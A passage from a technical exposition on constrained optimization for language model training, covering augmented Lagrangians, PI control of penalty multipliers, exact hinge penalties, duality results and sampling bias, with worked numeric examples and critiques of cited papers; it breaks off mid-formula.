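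The cosine problem, which minimizes $\cos x$ subject to $\sin x \le 0.6$, is a case of this. Its solution $x^* \approx 0.644$ has the multiplier 0.75. The curvature of the Lagrangian at that point is

$$-\cos x^* - 0.75 \sin x^* = -0.8 - 0.45 = -1.25.$$

Since the curvature is negative, $x^*$ is a local maximum of the Lagrangian. Gradient descent therefore amplifies any small deviation from $x^*$, even when the multiplier is adjusted at the same time.

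Minimizing the Lagrangian fully in every round doesn't help either, because the cost at the minimum still jumps from 1 to 0 as the multiplier rises past 1. Starting from zero with $\eta = 0.7$, the multiplier climbs to 1.12 and then repeats the values 0.70, 0.98, 1.26, 0.84 and 1.12. The cost is 1 in three of every five rounds and 0 in the other two, an average of exactly 0.6. The run therefore satisfies the limit on average, although no round has a cost near 0.6.

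### The augmented Lagrangian

Magnus Hestenes and Michael Powell separately proposed a remedy in 1969, and R. Tyrrell Rockafellar developed the version for inequality constraints in the early 1970s. They keep the multiplier and add a squared penalty. For one inequality constraint, the *augmented Lagrangian* is

$$L_\rho(x,\lambda) = f(x) + \frac{1}{2\rho}\Big(\big[\lambda + \rho\, g(x)\big]_+^2 - \lambda^2\Big).$$

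Where $\lambda + \rho\,g(x)$ is positive, this expands to $f(x) + \lambda g(x) + \tfrac{\rho}{2} g(x)^2$. The squared term thus acts on violations and on slack up to $\lambda/\rho$. With more slack than that, the constraint does not affect the gradient.

The classical algorithm, the *method of multipliers*, minimizes $L_\rho$ over $x$ with the multiplier $\lambda$ fixed, then updates $\lambda$ to $[\lambda + \rho\, g(x)]_+$ and repeats. Each round after the first starts from a better multiplier.

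In the cosine problem, a squared penalty on its own leaves an excess of about $0.75/\rho$, because it pushes against the objective only when the constraint is violated. In the augmented Lagrangian, the pressure against the objective is $\lambda + \rho\,g(x)$. Each multiplier update adds to $\lambda$ the pressure that the squared term provided in the last round. Once $\lambda$ reaches 0.75, the multiplier provides all the pressure needed, so the excess can be zero at a finite $\rho$.

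With $\rho = 10$ and a starting multiplier of zero, the cosine problem goes as follows.

| Round | $\sin x$ | Excess over 0.6 | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6973 | 0.0973 | 0.973 |
| 2 | 0.5726 | −0.0274 | 0.698 |
| 3 | 0.6064 | 0.0064 | 0.763 |
| 4 | 0.5984 | −0.0016 | 0.747 |
| 5 | 0.6004 | 0.0004 | 0.751 |

The first round is an ordinary squared penalty and exceeds the limit by nearly 0.1. By the fifth round, the excess is about half of what an ordinary squared penalty leaves at $\rho = 1000$.

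### How large the squared term must be

The squared term also repairs the curvature. At the solution it adds $\rho$ times the squared slope of the constraint function. In the cosine problem that slope is 0.8, so the total curvature is

$$-1.25 + 0.64\,\rho,$$

which is positive once $\rho$ exceeds about 1.95. Above this value, $x^*$ is a local minimum of the augmented Lagrangian at the correct multiplier. The method of multipliers needs somewhat more, about 3.9, because its multiplier step is as large as $\rho$ and would otherwise overshoot. Smaller multiplier steps work all the way down to 1.95.

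The general theorem, which Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien take from Bertsekas's textbook, concerns a strict local solution, one that is better than every other feasible point nearby. It requires three conditions:

- The gradients of the constraints that are tight at the solution are linearly independent.
- Every inequality is either tight with a positive multiplier or has room to spare.
- The plain Lagrangian curves upwards in every direction that keeps the tight constraints tight, to first order.

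The augmented Lagrangian is then strictly convex around the solution for all $\rho$ above some finite threshold. Gradient descent on $x$ combined with gradient ascent on the multiplier converges to the solution if it starts close enough and takes small enough steps, and the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien also prove a converse, that the stable resting points of these dynamics are always local solutions of the constrained problem. The cosine problem meets all three conditions. The third holds because the problem has only one variable, which leaves no direction in which the condition could fail.

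The theorem is local, so its guarantee covers only runs that begin near both the solution and its multiplier. The threshold also depends on curvature at a solution that the developer hasn't found yet. If gradient descent in the cosine problem reaches $\pi/2$, it gets stuck there, as it does with a hinge penalty, and the multiplier keeps rising while the cost remains at 1. A developer who sees this pattern in a training run has reason to suspect a bad starting point or a limit that the model can't meet.

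The theorem's requirement that a solution be strict is also a problem for large language models. In a standard transformer, scaling up the matrix that produces attention queries and scaling down the one that produces keys by the same factor leaves every output unchanged. A solution in parameter space is therefore part of a continuous family of equally good ones, so the theorem does not directly apply.

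### Controllers for the coefficient

Language model developers used feedback to adjust a penalty coefficient before they seriously took up constrained optimization. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI adjusted the KL coefficient $\beta$ in an early form of RLHF to keep the model's divergence from its reference near a target. After each batch, they computed the relative error, (KL − target)/target, clipped it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplied $\beta$ by one plus a tenth of the result. $\beta$ could therefore change by at most 2% per batch, so a tenfold increase would take at least 117 batches.

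This update is close to dual ascent on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of $\beta$ accumulates past errors. If training settles at the target, $\beta$ is the multiplier of a KL constraint. But nothing guarantees that training settles, or that the final model's divergence is within the target. The coefficient also never reaches zero, so the model is still penalized for divergence even when it is far below the target.

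In 2020, Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel applied PID control, which engineers have long used to regulate quantities such as temperature, to the multiplier in safe reinforcement learning. A PID controller's output is the sum of a proportional term, which depends on the current error, an integral term, which depends on the accumulated error, and a derivative term, which depends on how fast the error is changing. Dual ascent amounts to using only the integral term, with the multiplier as the output and the excess cost as the error. They found that adding the other two terms reduced oscillation and overshoot, but they had no convergence theorem.

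Without the derivative term this becomes PI control. Written as an update, it is

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(\lambda_t + \eta\, g_t + \omega\,(g_t - g_{t-1}),\; 0\big),$$

where $g_t$ is the excess in round $t$. Theorists call the same rule optimistic ascent. The new term works as a brake: when the violation is already shrinking, the difference is negative and the multiplier rises less, or starts to fall early.

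In the example with the 1% limit, setting $\omega$ to 1.5 removes the oscillation. The violation rate starts at 3.0%, rises to 3.5%, then falls through 3.0%, 2.4%, 1.9% and 1.5% to 1.1% in round 8, and it never drops below the limit. With $\omega = 1$, the rate still oscillates, but the swings halve every two rounds. When $\omega$ is above 3.75, the damping itself becomes unstable, and the rate jumps from one side of the limit to the other each round.

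### PI control as an augmented Lagrangian in disguise

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show that the brake and the squared penalty are the same thing. The derivation is easiest for an equality constraint $h(x) = 0$. A gradient step on the augmented Lagrangian weights the constraint's gradient by $m_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \rho\, h(x_t)$, and the multiplier then increases by $\eta\, h(x_{t+1})$. Subtracting the previous weight from the current one gives

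$$m_{t+1} - m_t = \eta\, h(x_t) + \rho\,\big(h(x_t) - h(x_{t-1})\big),$$

which is the PI rule with $\omega = \rho$. So if the two methods start from suitably matched multipliers, they produce identical values of $x$ at every step, although the multipliers they store are different. The proof uses only the fact that both methods compute the same gradients. It therefore covers any optimizer that works from gradients alone, including Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients and is a standard choice for training neural networks.

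They confirmed the match numerically by minimizing $\tfrac12 x^2$ subject to $e^x = e$, using gradient descent with momentum from $x = 2$. The two paths to the solution at $x = 1$ coincided. They then adopted a rule that practitioners use for the squared penalty, doubling $\omega$ whenever the violation had not shrunk by at least 1% since the previous step. $x$ overshot the solution with $\omega$ fixed but not with this schedule.

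The match is weaker for inequality constraints. Gradient steps on the augmented Lagrangian set negative values to zero in both the stored multiplier and the weight on the constraint's gradient, whereas PI control does so only once, so the two methods can follow different paths. They can still converge to the same set of points. If every inequality is either tight with a positive multiplier or slack, PI control converges locally to a solution exactly when the augmented Lagrangian with $\rho = \omega$ does. The speeds may differ, because the augmented Lagrangian shrinks the multiplier of a slack constraint by a factor of $1 - \eta/\rho$ per step, while PI control can set it to zero in one step.

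The local theorem therefore also applies to PI control, which can reach solutions that dual ascent can't, such as $x^*$ in the cosine problem. Raising $\omega$ makes more solutions reachable and damps oscillation, but a very large value slows convergence by making the problem ill-conditioned, with some directions far steeper than others. The right value depends on the unknown solution, so the developer still has to tune it. The theory guarantees convergence from any starting point only for convex problems with linear equality constraints, which excludes neural network training.

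### Several policy steps per batch

The equivalence holds only with exactly one policy step per multiplier update. Because generating responses takes a lot of compute, reinforcement learning algorithms for language models often sample a batch, measure the constraint violation, update the multiplier once, and then take several optimizer steps on the same batch. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien point out that only the first of those steps matches the augmented Lagrangian. The later steps hold the multiplier constant and so minimize the plain Lagrangian, which has the wrong curvature.

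In the cosine problem with $\omega = 10$ and a policy step size of 0.1, runs that start near $x^*$ converge to it with one policy step per multiplier update and a small $\eta$. They move away with four or more steps, because the correction computed for the first step keeps pushing $x$ after it has passed the solution, and the negative curvature magnifies the overshoot. An explicit squared penalty with $\rho = 10$ converges in both cases because its gradient is recomputed as $x$ moves. Lowering $\omega$ to 5 also restores convergence with four steps, but no general theorem guarantees that such a value exists.

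A developer who wants the theorem's guarantee can either update the multiplier after every policy step or write the squared penalty into the loss. The second option requires a new cost estimate after each step. The algorithm can compute one without new samples by reweighting the old responses by how much more or less likely they are under the updated policy.

In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) apply this approach to simulated robots. They hold the multiplier constant during the policy steps on a batch but add a squared penalty on the re-estimated excess. The penalty's coefficient is inversely proportional to the squared length of the cost gradient at the start of the batch. For a given excess, a shorter gradient means the parameters must move farther to get back to the limit, so the penalty is stronger where the cost is flatter. They report faster recovery from violations, with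 less loss of reward, than earlier multiplier and penalty methods.

Their squared term differs from the augmented Lagrangian's only in that it is zero whenever the policy is feasible. Belouadah and colleagues prove that, because of this, the term does not change the candidate solutions. But it does not make all of them stable. In the cosine problem, the curvature just below the limit would still be −1.25, so $x$ would drift away on the feasible side.

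Adaptive optimizers are less of an obstacle than repeated steps. The step-by-step match holds for Adam with equality constraints. It also holds for a safety limit as long as the multiplier and the weight on the cost gradient both stay positive, because the formulas are then the same. The convergence proofs, however, assume plain gradient descent. Adam divides out the overall size of the gradient, so doubling a large multiplier mostly changes the balance between reward and cost in the direction of the step, and does not double the push away from violations. Values of $\eta$ and $\omega$ that work with one optimizer may therefore not work with another.

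### Several constraints, and a multiplier for every state

Later work has tested these methods on problems with more than one constraint. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *LOCU*, trained a simulated ball to roll around a circle without leaving a boundary, going too fast or going too slowly. They tried 30 combinations of the three PID gains, with five runs each. Only a narrow range of gains, including an integral gain of 0.001, kept the costs fairly steady near their limits. Each curve fixes one gain and averages over all settings of the other two, so a poor average could include a good combination. Even so, the result suggests that gains that work for one constraint may not work for three.

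The multipliers can interfere with each other because they all act through a single policy update. If the gradients of two costs point in opposite directions, their penalties partly cancel, and both multipliers may keep growing without much effect. If the gradients nearly coincide, the penalties add up and the policy changes too much. Lim and Yoo solve a small optimization problem at each update to find the best joint step, which accounts for the angles between the gradients, instead of using multipliers that build up over training. In the local theorem, nearly parallel gradients nearly violate the linear independence condition.

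Some safety requirements need far more multipliers than that. A robot may have to be safe in every state, which means infinitely many constraints when the state space is continuous. Researchers have used a neural network to produce a multiplier for each state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why dual ascent oscillates more with such a network. The states share the network's weights, so a violation in one state also raises the multipliers of similar states that are safe. And when the policy changes which states it visits, the network can lose penalties that are still needed elsewhere. A language model with a limit for each prompt would have the same problems if a network supplied the multipliers. Storing a separate multiplier for every training example avoids sharing weights, but provides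 no multiplier for a new prompt.

Zhang and colleagues add the squared penalty of the augmented Lagrangian. Their algorithm computes the value that the method of multipliers would assign to each sampled state, then trains the network to predict it, as in ordinary supervised learning. In their robot simulations, this gave steadier training and better safety and reward than the methods they compared it with. Their convergence theorem assumes a convex problem, exact minimization in every round and a network that can represent the multipliers perfectly, which is much further from practice. They also say that PID control often fails to beat plain dual ascent in practice.

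*SPPID* (Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what each term of a PID controller does when training is idealized as continuous motion. The integral term enforces the constraint, and the proportional term creates the squared penalty of the augmented Lagrangian. The derivative term slows movement in directions that would change the constraint's value. In the limit of infinite derivative gain, $x$ can move only along surfaces where that value is constant.

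Their derivative term applies only to equality constraints. For inequalities they use PI control with a safeguard against *windup*, in which a controller stores up slack during a long compliant period and then reacts late to a new violation. The safeguard drives the stored value back to zero while the constraint is comfortably slack. In discrete steps, this controller produces the same multiplier update as gradient ascent on the augmented Lagrangian. Centorrino and colleagues prove convergence from any starting point only for convex problems. Their result for nonlinear equality constraints is again local, and none of these results account for the finite steps and sampled costs of a training run.

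## What the theorems say about language model policies

Most global guarantees for penalties and multipliers require a convex problem. Constrained fine-tuning is convex if the optimizer can choose any probabilities for the responses, but training changes a network's weights, and the problem is not convex in the weights. The theorems therefore describe the ideal policy precisely, including the coefficient it needs, but guarantee much less about the trained model. The formulas below again maximize the objective and use $x$ for a prompt.

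### Subtracting the cost from each reward

Subtracting $\lambda\,c(x,y)$ from the reward of each response amounts to a linear penalty, not a hinge on the average cost $C$. The two coincide only if costs are never negative and the threshold is zero, in which case $\max(C - 0,\, 0) = C$.

With the hinge penalty that Pandit and colleagues use, the cost affects the gradient only while the average cost is above the threshold, so the algorithm has to estimate that average before it can penalize any response. A theorem about this hinge does not apply to a training run that simply subtracts the cost from each reward.

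### Convex in the probabilities but not in the weights

If the optimizer can set every probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ directly, the average reward and average cost are linear, since each is a sum of these probabilities multiplied by fixed numbers. Subtracting the KL term makes the objective strictly concave, meaning it curves downward everywhere. Maximizing a concave function under a linear constraint is a convex problem, so every local maximum is a global maximum. Li and colleagues point out that this structure disappears when the variables are a network's weights.

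Choosing between two models with a coin flip averages their violation rates, but averaging their weights does not. For example, suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ and violates the constraint with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which is 88% at $\theta = 2$ and 0.25% at $\theta = -6$. A system that flips a coin to decide which of these two models answers has a violation rate of 44%, the average of their rates. A single model with the average weight, −2, has a rate of 12%.

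The curvature causes no problems in this tiny model, because every violation rate strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one weight. But a large network shares its weights among all prompts, so a change that helps on one prompt can hurt on another. The network may also be unable to represent some combinations of probabilities, and training can stop at a point that is not the global optimum.

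### An example with two responses

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The violating answer earns a reward of 1.0 and the compliant one earns 0.6. The reference model gives the violating answer 20% of the time, and the KL weight $\beta$ is 0.1. If the trained policy violates with probability $p$, the objective with a linear penalty is

$$0.6 + 0.4p - \lambda p - 0.1\left[p \ln\frac{p}{0.2} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.8}\right].$$

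Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives

$$\ln\frac{4p}{1-p} = \frac{0.4 - \lambda}{0.1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p(\lambda) = \frac{1}{1 + 4e^{10(\lambda - 0.4)}}.$$

This is a case of a general formula, in which the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{(r - \lambda c)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The coefficient that gives a violation rate of $p$ is $\lambda = 0.4 + 0.1 \ln\frac{1-p}{4p}$, which is about 0.72 for a rate of 1% and about 1.18 for a rate of 0.01%. The table compares the linear penalty with a hinge on the average with a 1% threshold.

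| Coefficient | Violation rate, linear penalty | Violation rate, hinge at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 93% |
| 0.40 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| 0.72 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1.18 | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 2.00 | 3 in 100 million | 1.0% |

The hinge and linear penalties have the same effect while the model's rate is over the 1% limit. When the penalty coefficient is above 0.72, the multiplier of the 1% constraint, the hinge penalty holds the rate at 1%, while the linear penalty keeps pushing it lower.

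No finite coefficient brings the violation rate $p$ to zero. An exact penalty requires the gain per unit of violation to stay bounded, but the KL term makes that gain grow without bound as $p$ approaches zero. Each further tenfold reduction in the rate adds about 0.23 to the required coefficient. A hinge with a threshold of zero is the same penalty, so it has the same limitation.

The KL weight also determines how sensitive the violation rate is to the linear penalty's coefficient. *What Is Lost in Post-Training* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) uses the same formula to explain why weak regularization turns small differences in reward into strong preferences. If $\beta$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01 in the example, the coefficient needed for a 1% violation rate falls to 0.43, but a coefficient of 0.39 now gives a rate of 40%. With no KL term, any coefficient below 0.4 gives 100% violations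 and any above it gives none. At exactly 0.4 every rate is equally good, so the linear penalty can't single out 1%.

### Which duality results carry over

Much of the theory comes from *constrained Markov decision processes*, in which an agent takes a series of actions and must keep its accumulated costs within limits. For each multiplier, the Lagrangian has a best attainable value. The lowest of these values is at least the constrained optimum, and the difference between the two is the *duality gap*. If the gap is zero and some multiplier attains this lowest value, that multiplier supports the optimum globally, as the exact penalty theorem requires.

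Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that the duality gap is zero if rewards are bounded and the Slater condition holds. Their proof uses the fact that for any two policies, there is a third whose reward and constraint values are weighted averages of theirs, so the best attainable reward is a concave function of the constraint limit. In a task with many steps, they construct the third policy by averaging how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. For a language model that gives a single answer, averaging the two policies' probabilities for each answer is enough.

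This result and the conclusion about penalties both carry over to the ideal language model policy, which can be any distribution over outputs. A hinge penalty on the constraint's average value is then exact for any coefficient above the optimal Lagrange multiplier. This still holds with a KL term because the objective stays concave.

The version for networks is weaker. Paternain and colleagues assume that the network can approximate every possible policy to within $\nu$ in every state. Their bound on the resulting loss in the dual problem's value is proportional to $\nu$, but it also contains the multiplier of a slightly tighter constraint. For a model that gives single answers, with rewards and costs between 0 and 1 and a limit of 1%, the tighter limit is $1\% - \nu$. If $\nu$ is more than one percentage point, no policy can meet that limit, so the multiplier is infinite and the bound guarantees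 nothing. Keeping the approximation error under 1% on every prompt is demanding, because the network must match even policies that treat nearly identical prompts in opposite ways. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that commonly used policy networks are generally not universal approximators.

The convergence theorem in "Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap" also assumes that the learning algorithm comes within a fixed distance of the Lagrangian's global maximum for every multiplier. The paper tests this on a grid where an agent could reach its goal over a safe bridge or a shorter unsafe one, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge 99% of the time. When a shortest-path algorithm solved each round exactly, the duality gap practically vanished. With one policy gradient step per round, the gap shrank more slowly. When the policy had to treat groups of neighboring squares alike,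 the gap grew with the size of the groups.

The zero duality gap also depends on the environment being known. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap, in which the agent must meet its limit under the worst of several possible transition probabilities. This problem affects agents that act over many turns in an uncertain environment. It does not arise for single answers, because the highest of several average costs is still a convex function of the output probabilities.

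### A safety theorem that does not need convexity

Pandit and colleagues prove a guarantee for the hinge penalty on average cost without using duality. Let $\hat\pi$ maximize the penalized objective, let $\pi^*$ be the best feasible policy, and let every reward satisfy $|r| \le R_{\max}$. Their theorem states that $\hat\pi$ earns at least as much reward as $\pi^*$, and that if $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, the average cost of $\hat\pi$ exceeds the threshold by at most $\varepsilon$.

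The derivation takes two lines. Write $J$ for average reward and $e$ for the excess of $\hat\pi$ over the threshold. Since $\pi^*$ pays no penalty and $\hat\pi$ is optimal,

$$J(\hat\pi) - \lambda e \ge J(\pi^*), \qquad \text{so} \qquad e \le \frac{J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*)}{\lambda}.$$

The excess can't be negative, so $\hat\pi$ earns at least as much reward as $\pi^*$, though the extra reward may come from its violations. The numerator is at most the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, this gives $e \le R_{\max}/\lambda$, as in the theorem. But if rewards can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, the difference is $2R_{\max}$, and the coefficient $\lambda$ has to be at least $2R_{\max}/\varepsilon$.

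The proof by Pandit and colleagues gets the smaller constant by assuming that the average reward of $\pi^*$ is non-negative, which does not follow from $|r| \le R_{\max}$. In a small counterexample, the compliant answer earns −1 and the violating one +1, with a limit of 20%, no KL term and $\varepsilon = 0.6$. The stated coefficient is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Each unit of violation gains 2 units of reward, more than the penalty, so the best policy always violates, and its excess of 0.8 over the limit is larger than $\varepsilon$. With twice the coefficient, the violation rate is exactly 20%. Replacing $R_{\max}$ with the full range of the rewards corrects the error.

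If the objective includes a KL term, the numerator also gains $\beta$ times the divergence of $\pi^*$ from the reference model. In the two-response example with a 1% limit, the theorem then requires a coefficient of about 42 to guarantee an excess of at most one percentage point, although any coefficient above 0.72 gives no excess. The theorem is loose because it assumes little. It compares only two policies and never mixes them, so it holds for network weights as well as for output distributions.

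The theorem assumes that training finds the global optimum of the penalized objective. A bound of the same form holds under a weaker condition, that the model's penalized score is at least that of some feasible policy. Gradient training guarantees neither condition. Pandit and colleagues also don't use their theorem to set the coefficient. They train with a moderate $\lambda$, chosen by trying several values without using $R_{\max}$. One of those values was 30, for which the corrected bound guarantees an excess of at most one percentage point only if the rewards span no more than 0.3.

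The optimum is easy to find in one setting. Pandit and colleagues also apply the penalty when the model is in use. The model generates $N$ candidate answers, and the system returns the one with the highest reward minus $\lambda$ times its own excess cost. Choosing the highest of $N$ scores requires no training, so the guarantee holds, again with the full reward range in place of $R_{\max}$, provided that at least one candidate is within the threshold. Ten independent candidates are almost never all unsafe if 20% of samples for a prompt are unsafe, but they are all unsafe about 35% of the time if 90% are.

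### Bounding the coefficient with a safe model

When the problem is convex, the Slater bound on the multiplier gives a much better coefficient. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) applies this bound to language models. The objective $f$ is the average reward minus the KL penalty, and the bound is the difference between $f(\pi^*)$ and the value of $f$ at a safe policy, divided by that policy's slack.

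In the two-response example, the safe policy can be the one that always complies. Its value of $f$ is 0.5777 and its slack is 0.01, while the best policy within the 1% limit has an $f$ of 0.5859. The bound on the multiplier is therefore $(0.5859 - 0.5777)/0.01 = 0.82$, close to the true value of 0.72.

Replacing the unknown $f(\pi^*)$ with the highest possible reward, 1.0, gives a bound of 42. Using the exact unconstrained optimum, 0.846, gives 27, but a real unconstrained training run might reach a lower value, which would make the bound too small. With a hinge penalty, a coefficient of 27 or 42 keeps the optimal policy's violation rate at 1%. With a linear penalty, either coefficient would nearly eliminate violations, so the bound is useful only for penalties that are zero below the threshold.

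The bound disappears if the limit is zero and costs are never negative, because then no policy can have any slack. Du and colleagues tune their version of the bound by experiment, which gives up its guarantee.

### Exact penalties in safe reinforcement learning

Robotics researchers used hinge penalties for policy training before language model developers did. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) added one to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The method, P3O, estimates the average cost of the updated policy and penalizes the excess over each limit. The paper includes a proof that the penalty is exact for this update if the coefficient is at least the largest multiplier, but the coefficient must in fact be strictly larger.

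The theorems also show why a very large penalty coefficient is a bad idea. P3O evaluates a new policy on states that the old policy visited, and the resulting worst-case error grows in proportion to the coefficient, the number of constraints and the square root of the divergence between the two policies. For a language model that gives single answers, this source of error disappears if the algorithm treats each answer as one action, because the policy does not influence which prompts arrive. The error remains for agents whose earlier actions determine what they see next.

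*Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) argues that P3O's penalty is too weak for severe violations and has no well-defined slope at the limit. Its method, EPO, penalizes the excess linearly near the limit, quadratically far from it and with a blend in between. As the coefficient grows without bound, the optimal policies converge to a constrained solution. With only the linear part, a finite coefficient above the largest Lagrange multiplier is enough to obtain such a solution. Both results assume that training finds the global maximum at each coefficient.

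In practice, EPO smooths the kink by replacing the excess $u$ with $\ln(1 + e^u)$, so the penalty is no longer exact. The smoothed function has a slope of one half at the limit, and its slope is still positive when the model is compliant. Unscaled violation rates differ so little from a 1% limit that this slope hardly changes, so the smoothed penalty is almost a linear penalty with half the coefficient. In the two-response example, a coefficient of 2 would give a violation rate of about 0.06%, compared with 1% under the hinge.

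*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a penalty designed to reward slack up to a ceiling. When the excess $u$ is negative, the penalty is $\alpha(e^{u/\alpha} - 1)$, which levels off at $-\alpha$. With a coefficient $c$ above the multiplier, the optimum settles below the limit by roughly $\alpha \ln(c/\lambda^*)$. For $\alpha = 0.005$ and a coefficient of twice the multiplier, the margin is about a third of a percentage point. A developer might well want such a margin, but its size depends on the coefficient, a dependence that an exact hinge avoids.

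Exact penalties also extend to separate limits for each state. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) uses a single coefficient for all of them, which must be at least the largest multiplier of any state. In language models, the states are prompts. Suppose a second prompt has the same reference violation rate as the first, but its violating answer is worth 1.0 more than the compliant one, compared with 0.4 more for the first prompt. A 1% limit on the second prompt has a multiplier of 1.32, so a common hinge coefficient has to exceed 1.32. A linear penalty of 0.72, which gives the first prompt a 1% violation rate, would leave the second at 80%. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) warns that the multiplier may tend to infinity in critically dangerous states, where no finite coefficient is exact.

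### From the average model to the final one

Du and colleagues' algorithm alternates between training a policy and updating a multiplier. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a model to people's choices between pairs of answers without training a separate reward model. Their theorem bounds both the loss in the objective and the constraint violation. Each bound has a term that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, plus errors from limited preference data and from estimating the constrained quantity. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn uniformly at random from all the rounds. To deploy exactly what the theorem covers, a company could keep every model and pick one at random for each prompt, which is expensive for large models.

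Du and colleagues leave the extension to network weights as future work. Most of their experiments fix the multiplier at 1, 2, 3 or 4 rather than adjusting it to meet the threshold.

In an average over rounds, later slack can also cancel earlier excess. A stricter measure prevents this by averaging only the positive part, $\max(C_t - d,\, 0)$. For a rate that alternates between 0% and 2% under a limit of 1%, the plain average excess is zero, while the stricter measure is half a percentage point. If a theorem bounds the stricter measure by 0.05 percentage points, then by Markov's inequality at most 5% of the models exceed the limit by a full point or more. A randomly chosen model is therefore unlikely to exceed the limit by that much, but the last model still could.

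Li and colleagues' optimistic primal-dual method makes a provisional update of the policy and the multiplier, then uses it to make the actual update. They prove that the distance from the latest policy and multiplier to the optimal ones shrinks at least geometrically if the method can choose any output distribution and solve each step exactly. The proof also assumes the Slater condition, bounded rewards and a reference model that gives every response at least some minimum probability.

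The theorem measures the policy's distance by KL divergence, which must be very small for the bound to be useful when the limit is tight. For 0/1 costs, Pinsker's inequality bounds the excess by the square root of half the divergence. The bound therefore allows an excess of 10 percentage points at a divergence of 0.02, and guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.1 points requires a divergence of at most 0.000002.

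For network weights, the theorem guarantees only that the last model ends up in a neighborhood of the optimum. The neighborhood's size depends on the error in each update and on how much of the distance to the optimum remains after each round. If 99% remains, the bound allows a final error of 200 times the theorem's error term for a single round. That term also depends on the probability of the least likely response, which is tiny for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, some 100-token response must have a probability below $10^{-469}$. The result gives good reason to expect less oscillation, but a developer could hardly use it to compute a violation rate.

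Li and colleagues compare the optimistic and standard methods on an example with two responses and a limit of 30% on one of them. The optimistic method converges, while the standard one keeps oscillating. This difference depends partly on the step sizes. Both methods used a multiplier step of 0.6, and a calculation near the solution suggests that the standard method, with simultaneous updates, would also converge with a step below about 0.24. Li and colleagues also chose large steps in their language model runs to strain the standard method. In these runs, they replace the latest excess $g_t$ in the multiplier update with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$. This is PI control applied to the logarithm of the multiplier, with equal gains on the excess and on its latest change.

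### Rare violations with high rewards

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a framework for controlling AI agents that use software tools, argues that finite penalties cannot replace hard constraints. In his example, a safe action earns nothing. A risky action earns $G$ with probability $1 - q$ and causes a violation with probability $q$, which incurs a penalty of $M$. The risky action has the higher expected reward whenever

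$$(1-q)\,G - qM > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad q < \frac{G}{G+M}.$$

For any finite penalty $M$ the developer sets in advance, a risky action is worth taking if its chance of causing a violation is low enough. With $G = 1$ and $M = 1000$, the action is worth taking whenever it goes wrong less than about once in a thousand times.

The argument is correct, but it depends on the developer fixing the penalty before knowing $q$ and on the limit being exactly zero. If the developer knows that $q$ is never below some minimum $q_{\min}$, a penalty above $G(1-q_{\min})/q_{\min}$ rules out the risky action. If the requirement allows some positive rate $d$, a hinge on the average with coefficient $G/d$ enforces the limit for every $q$. When $q$ is at most $d$, the risky action is already within the limit. When $q$ is larger, each unit of violation yields a gain of at most $G(1-q)/q$, which is less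 than $G/d$.

Scaling the coefficient to the reward range also makes the penalty harder to optimize. For $G = 1$ and a limit of one violation in 100,000, the coefficient is 100,000. The optimum is correct, but each step taken while the violation rate is over the limit is far larger than the steps that improve the reward. The penalty also switches on or off according to an estimate from a batch that will usually contain no violations.

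Besanson's alternative is a check that blocks forbidden actions before the agent carries them out. In his example, meeting a limit of zero means blocking every attempt at the risky action, since nobody can know in advance which attempt will go wrong, so the agent gives up $G$ every time. An ordinary language model cannot meet such a limit through training alone, so the developer has to add a filter or allow a positive rate of violations.

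## Sampling error: batches, rare violations and new prompts

The theorems on penalties and multipliers use a policy's true average cost, but training relies on estimates from batches of a few hundred responses. With a hinge penalty, sampling noise shifts the violation rate at which the policy is held. When violations are rare, most batches may contain none. Even an accurate estimate applies only to the kind of prompts it came from, so a developer who wants a guarantee has to test the finished model on new prompts.

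### The hinge of a noisy average

Sampling noise biases a hinge penalty because errors in comparing the batch average with the threshold do not cancel. A linear penalty has no such bias, since batch averages are correct on average.

Suppose the limit and the true violation rate are both 5%, and each batch has 256 responses. The standard error of the measured rate is $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95/256}$, or about 1.4 percentage points. The measured rate exceeds the limit in about half the batches, and the rest count as zero excess. The average apparent excess is therefore about 0.5 points, although the true excess is zero.

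If the noise is normal with standard error $\sigma$ and the true excess is $u = C - d$, the average measured hinge is

$$u\,\Phi(u/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(u/\sigma),$$

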